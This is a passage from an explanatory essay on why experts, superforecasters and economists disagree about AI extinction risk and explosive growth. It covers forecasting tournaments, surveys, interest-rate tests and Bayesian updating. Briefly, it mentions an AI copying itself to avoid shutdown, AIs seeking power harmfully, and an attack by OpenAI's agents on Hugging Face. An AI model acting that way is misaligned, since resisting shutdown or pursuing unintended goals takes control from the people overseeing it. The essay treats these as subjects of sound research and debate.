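Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence because they don't expect tests on weaker systems to make the first dangerous one safe. Yudkowsky thinks researchers might need many decades, so an extra two years would help little. The pair's advice therefore depends less than Amodei's on whether there is an intelligence explosion.

By Jones's figures, the case for a halt largely follows from its supporters' estimate of the risk. Soares's estimate of 69% is far above the 29% that people with risk aversion of 2 should accept even for doubled lifespans. Economists who reject a halt usually have to argue that the risk is much lower, because a risk as high as Soares's estimate would be worth taking in very few of Jones's cases.

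Whether a halt is justified also depends on how long it lasts. A temporary pause postpones AI's benefits, so it might be justified if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That would give up whatever benefits only superintelligence could bring. By Jones's figures, the risk would have to be around 29% to justify a permanent ban if those benefits included a doubling of lifespans, or around 5% if they were only faster growth.

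Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Progress in algorithms would make a long halt harder to enforce. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips much more easily than a room with 400. A long halt would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips, and governments would find it much harder to monitor other countries' research than their chips.

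## Why has debate not brought the forecasts together?

Whether AI should be slowed or stopped depends largely on how dangerous it is. Researchers have twice brought worried experts and sceptical forecasters together to discuss that danger at length. In the more intensive project, the groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Four months of arguments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. Over four months they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100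 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, so a disaster that spared a few remote islands might not have counted. A future in which AIs took all power but left people alive would not have counted either.

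Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

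Another question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, which is half the usual threshold for explosive growth. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% and the AI specialists' was 25%. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) shows that the 25% comes from only five people. When a survey after the tournament asked the same question, the median was 5% among 23 AI specialists and 3% among 78 superforecasters. The survey had more respondents but didn't reward accuracy or include discussion, so neither result is clearly better. The ninefold gap in the tournament is therefore much weaker evidence of a deadlock than it looks.

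Hadshar also found inconsistent answers. In the later survey, the superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3% chance by 2100 but a 3.8% chance by 2070, although the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. A difference between two groups' medians may partly reflect careless answers to questions about such distant and unlikely events.

Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to agreement with one another, but it did not do the same for the AI specialists or bring the two groups closer together. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive became 38% less spread out, while the specialists' became 35% more spread out.

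Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
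| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models' unexpectedly fast improvement explains all four of these results, so they probably aren't independent. Counted as one surprise, they favour the specialists by between two and four to one. If they were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

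That is a reason to trust the specialists more about AI progress, but it gives little reason to trust them more about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which covered subjects from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

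### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the effective altruism community, a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously. Because the institute chose people for their opinions, the project can show whether people who start far apart will converge, but not how far apart typical experts are.

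The participants had eight weeks to read, write and talk by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
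| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the five-point fall wasn't clearly due to the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

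The two groups disagreed most about what would follow powerful AI, which both strongly expected this century. The sceptics thought AI could be better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking and still take centuries to become the dominant force in the world. They doubted that AIs would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, thought that killing every human would remain difficult, and expected society to respond more competently to the dangers. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

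The two groups also started from different general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Hanson and Yudkowsky were likewise divided over which historical comparison to use. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments, but said they would change their minds if AIs demonstrated dangerous abilities.

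The institute asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics' other main cruxes concerned lethal technologies and AIs that harmfully seek power, while the worried group's concerned alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of AI progress weren't strong cruxes for either group.

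A calculation shows why good cruxes are rare. A worried forecaster might give catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic 2%. The worried forecaster thinks a certain dangerous ability is 80% likely to appear by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 30% if it did and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks the ability is only 10% likely to appear, and he would move to 11% if it did and 1% if it didn't. The 23-point gap between them would shrink to 19 points if the ability appeared and to four if it didn't.

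This works only because they disagree about how likely the ability is. If they thought it equally likely, neither would expect the news to narrow their gap on average, because neither could expect it to move either estimate in a particular direction. So settling the dispute requires a near-term event that one side expects and the other doesn't, and that both consider relevant. The 22 participants spent eight weeks looking for one, with little success.

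Agreement about policy may be easier. Some of the sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same response. That isn't always true by Jones's reasoning about acceptable risk, but a 1% chance would still justify spending a lot on safety.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

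Growth forecasts might differ because people expect AI to have different capabilities, or because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. Cunningham, who collected published forecasts in 2025, argued that the first explanation matters more. On this view, Acemoglu and the supporters of explosive growth mostly agree about economics. Acemoglu forecasts a small gain because he assumes modest AI, while the others forecast an enormous one because they assume AI that can do nearly everything.

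*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this by describing three possible levels of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it could do almost all of those that take five days, and robotic taxis could drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, it would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and might finish years of research in days. The descriptions covered what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people used it.

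Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast American growth under each. Not everyone answered every question.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 (middle half of answers) | Median growth forecast for 2045–49 | The same if progress is rapid |
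|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7% to 20% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 5% to 20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 5% to 15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 5% to 25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists and AI experts gave very similar probabilities of rapid AI progress, but differed by almost two percentage points on its effect on growth. Disagreement within each group was larger than the gap between the groups' medians. The experts' forecasts varied mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about AI progress accounted for only 5.2% of the variance, according to a summary of the study in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

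So better evidence about AI progress might not change economists' forecasts much. If the median economist became certain of rapid progress by 2030, they would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s from 2.5% to 3.5%. That is a large change by ordinary standards, and would make the economy about a quarter bigger by 2050. But 3.5% is still below the 4.06% that American growth averaged between 1951 and 1973, and far from explosive.

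The economists' most common reason for expecting limited growth was that AI would spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that very capable AI might hold growth down by causing unrest or even an existential catastrophe.

Cunningham has a good reply to the 5.2% figure. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the growth forecasts extend to 2049. One person might expect AI to stop improving soon after 2030, while another expects it to become superintelligent by 2035. If both thought rapid progress by 2030 equally likely, the study would count their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, although they disagree about AI. The main charts of the spread of forecasts also show any growth forecast above 10% as 10%, which hides how far the highest forecasts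 are from the rest.

The sample is another weakness. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but couldn't adjust for interest in AI.

Assumptions about how much companies will use AI may matter more than either side's theory. In a model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), American growth reaches 15% a year in an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of all cognitive work by 2030. The economists in the survey forecast only 3.3% for the late 2020s, even with rapid progress. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because in the model companies actually use AI for almost half of this work, while the economists were told only that AI would be able to do most of it.

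### What interest rates might reveal

Surveys depend on what people say, so some economists have looked at what investors do with their money. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that applies to both explosive growth and extinction. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer a higher interest rate to persuade anyone to lend.

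In a standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is approximately

*ρ* + *p* + *γ* × *g*

where *ρ* is how impatient people are, *p* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Jones's calculations. The table takes *ρ* as 1% and *γ* as 1.

| What people expect | Real interest rate |
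|---|---|
| Growth of 2% and no risk of extinction | 3% |
| Growth of 30% and no risk of extinction | 31% |
| Growth of 2% and a 10% yearly risk of extinction | 13% |

For most of 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year. That is close to the figure in the first row and far below the others. If investors understood the issue and the model was right, they expected neither explosive growth nor extinction soon.

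The test reveals little about smaller or more distant risks, however. A 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate, so rates can't show whether the worried participants or the sceptics were right in 2023. Rates are more informative about forecasts of disaster very soon, since a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add about seven points.

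Interest rates also change for many other reasons. The same American bonds had negative yields after inflation for part of 2021, and those yields later rose in large part because of government borrowing and central banks' efforts to control inflation. A further rise would be hard to interpret, because it might reflect hopes of growth, fear of extinction or larger budget deficits.

AI could lower interest rates even while making the economy grow faster. People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, and if most of the new wealth goes to a few owners, everybody else's consumption may not grow much. The formula linking interest rates to growth applies best when people expect to share in that growth.

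A deeper objection is that investors may be wrong, and the few who know better can't correct the price. Someone certain that the world will end in 2036 could benefit by taking out a twenty-year loan and spending the money. But banks limit how much they will lend, and the borrower gains at most a more comfortable decade. An investor who is right about an ordinary crash can become very rich, and so has more influence on prices. Investors have also missed dangers that mattered to them. American share prices reached a record in February 2020, weeks after the coronavirus began to spread.

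The test is therefore decent evidence that most investors don't share the doomers' expectations, but weaker evidence that those expectations are wrong. Investors have money at stake, but many of them may never have considered the question.

### The same evidence, different conclusions

*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, attributes the deadlock to different starting beliefs and arguments too weak to overcome them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in response to evidence, shows how even people who reason perfectly can keep disagreeing for this reason.

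The rule is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 25% is odds of one to three, and 2% is odds of one to 49. To update on a piece of evidence, a person multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The tournament's two groups gave roughly 2% and 25% to the claim that world growth will exceed 15% in some year this century. Suppose both groups learned that AI had greatly sped up AI research, and agreed that this finding was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first group's odds would rise from 1:49 to 3:49, or about 6%, and the second group's from 1:3 to 3:3, or 50%. Both groups would have updated correctly on the same evidence, but the gap between them would have grown from 23 percentage points to 44.

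| Independent findings of this strength | Started at 2% | Started at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 25% |
| One | 6% | 50% |
| Two | 16% | 75% |
| Three | 36% | 90% |
| Five | 83% | 99% |

Enough evidence would eventually bring the two estimates together, but it would take five alarming findings like this one to get them within 20 percentage points of each other. Arguments about a future superintelligence are rarely as strong as one such finding, and many of them overlap. A single reassuring finding of the same strength would lower the estimates to about 0.7% and 10%. That would narrow the gap, but the second person would still be far more worried.

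People also disagree about how strong the evidence is. A doomer could see the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an early example of AIs pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, while a sceptic could see it as the kind of fault that any new technology has and that engineers then fix. If the sceptic thinks such accidents are equally likely whether or not AI will eventually kill everyone, the attack shouldn't change their estimate of that risk.

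Public arguments show a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to separate what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of AI. But LeCun expected people's own AI assistants to block hostile AIs, much as a filter blocks spam, while Yampolskiy thought that permanent safety would require software with no faults for a century or more.

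Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated. This may be one reason debates keep returning to the same points, since it is hard to argue against an unstated premise. The study covers only what people said on one podcast, and their public arguments may not be what originally convinced them.

Starting beliefs may differ between professions partly because of who chooses to enter them. If 1,000 students read Yudkowsky's argument, 50 were convinced, and 30 of those became AI safety researchers, a later survey of AI safety researchers would find almost complete agreement with an argument that 95% of the students had rejected. Economics may likewise attract people who like to explain the world with past data. Coey thinks economists expect less growth than AI researchers largely because economists take weak links so seriously.

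Selection makes agreement within a profession weaker evidence than it looks, but it doesn't show which profession is mistaken. People who become volcanologists are unusually interested in eruptions, and they are still the best people to ask about them. But volcanoes erupt often enough for volcanologists to discover their mistakes. Nobody has seen a superintelligence or an economy that runs without people, so AI safety researchers and economists can't discover theirs in the same way.

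Friends and colleagues may reinforce the effect. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because people trust their peers to notice important new evidence. Relying on peers is a reasonable way to save effort, but if everyone in a group is waiting for the others, the whole group may respond slowly to new evidence.

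Disputes about growth should be easier to settle than disputes about extinction, because a forecast of 30% growth within a decade will soon prove right or wrong, while a forecast that AI will kill everyone may look wrong until it comes true. AI Frontiers argues that the huge range of growth forecasts comes from three assumptions, each of which already implies predictions that people can test.

New systems may be changing minds more than debates did. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the June 2026 update to the institute's regular panel survey, reports that the share of experts who thought AI would most probably be the "technology of the century" had risen from 38% to 53% since the first survey. Superforecasters' most common answer had also changed, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But a person can think AI will be as important as electricity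 and still give extinction a probability of 0.1% or 20%.
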